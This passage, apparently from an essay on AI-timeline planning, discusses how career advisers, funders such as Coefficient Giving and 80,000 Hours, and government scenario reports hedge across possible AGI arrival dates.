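Todd gives a more specific rule in The Cognitive Revolution's *Your Biggest Lever*, an interview from May 2026. He says the important horizon is the time until the years when a person could do the most good, which may include the years after AGI arrives, and that everyone should plan over at least five to ten years. He adds that a year of training that makes someone 20% more productive makes up for the lost time in four or five years, so it is worthwhile even with a five-year horizon. This is slightly too generous if the five years include the year of training, because she would then do 4.8 years' worth of work (four years at 1.2 times the rate) instead of five. She would have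 to become 25% more productive to break even. Todd thinks people can often gain more than this, for example by learning machine learning or moving into policy.

Kinds of work suit different dates as well. The next table combines examples from Forethought and Delaney.

| Work | Arrival date it suits best |
|---|---|
| Safety rules and policy inside the leading AI companies | Within a few years |
| Detailed plans that use existing safety techniques | Within a few years |
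| Policy work in the US government | Almost any date |
| Policy work in China and in middle-sized countries | Around 2035 or later |
| Support for candidates in state or junior national elections | Around 2035 or later |
| Recruiting students and building a movement | A decade or more away |

A candidate who might hold high office in 2040 needs support now, at the start of her career, and a community of safety researchers in China will take years to grow.

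### What funders, advisers and governments do

Coefficient Giving now hedges on a large scale. In *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the head of its grantmaking in those two areas reports that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. Its reason is that transformative AI may arrive within the next few years, and it thinks most of the work would be worth doing even if transformative AI arrived much later. It doesn't base this spending on a published median or on a stated probability like the 10% of 2016.

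In 2025 Claire Zabel started a team at Coefficient Giving that plans only for arrival within a few years. The other AI teams each cover a subject and plan for a range of dates. Staff have also made decisions faster, in one case taking 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million towards an institute for mathematicians who work on AI safety. But they still make grants that last for years, including a recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI. Part of the growth is unrelated to early arrival, because Coefficient Giving expects many new donors and wants organisations to be ready to use their money. It doesn't say how much of the budget is meant for each date, so outsiders can't compare the split with the rule.

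*AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a funder's recruitment post from spring 2026, describes staff time as a tighter constraint than money. Shorter timelines led the funder's staff to spend more time identifying missing organisations and finding people to found them. This takes far more staff time per dollar than judging applications, so they had to close an open call for proposals to make room for it. Applicants with ideas that the staff had not thought of lost out from this hedge against early arrival.

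In April 2025, 80,000 Hours announced in *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* that it would concentrate on AGI because companies might plausibly develop it by 2030. It would do less to build the wider effective altruism movement, the kind of slow work Ord fears people now undervalue. It asked readers to consider plans that produce results sooner, whatever cause they worked on, but did not think that everyone should move into AI.

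80,000 Hours (2026) uses a later date in the strategy it published in May. According to the strategy, AI will be able to do most economically valuable cognitive work "likely by 2040", and potentially much sooner. In a footnote, the organisation explains that it chose a conservative date so that the page would not become outdated, and asks readers not to treat it as its current forecast. Someone who missed the footnote could easily take 2040 as the year to plan for.

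For individual careers, Todd uses three scenarios:

- Companies automate AI research within a few years, and AGI follows by about 2030.
- Obstacles delay the automation of AI research until the early 2030s, and very powerful AI arrives by the end of that decade.
- Progress stalls, perhaps for several decades, because computing power becomes too expensive.

He considers the third scenario increasingly unlikely but still plans for it. He tells people to weigh each scenario by its probability, its leverage and how much more capable they could become in the time it allows.

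Public bodies use scenarios too, but they usually don't weight them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which a large group of experts wrote for governments, treats it as plausible that progress up to 2030 will slow, continue at its recent rate or accelerate dramatically. The OECD's *Exploring Possible AI Trajectories through 2030* has four scenarios, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. In 2023 the UK Government Office for Science published five scenarios for 2030, ranging from highly capable AI that behaves unpredictably to AI that disappoints its users.

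The international report recommends no particular policies, and none of the three documents commits a government to spending anything. Officials can reasonably use the scenarios to choose general measures that would work in all of them. But a ministry can't use them to divide a budget, and a minister can still prepare only for the scenario he prefers, like Ord's mayor below the volcano. Giving the fastest scenario even a rough probability, such as 10% or 20%, would give officials a starting point for deciding how much of the preparation to aim at it.
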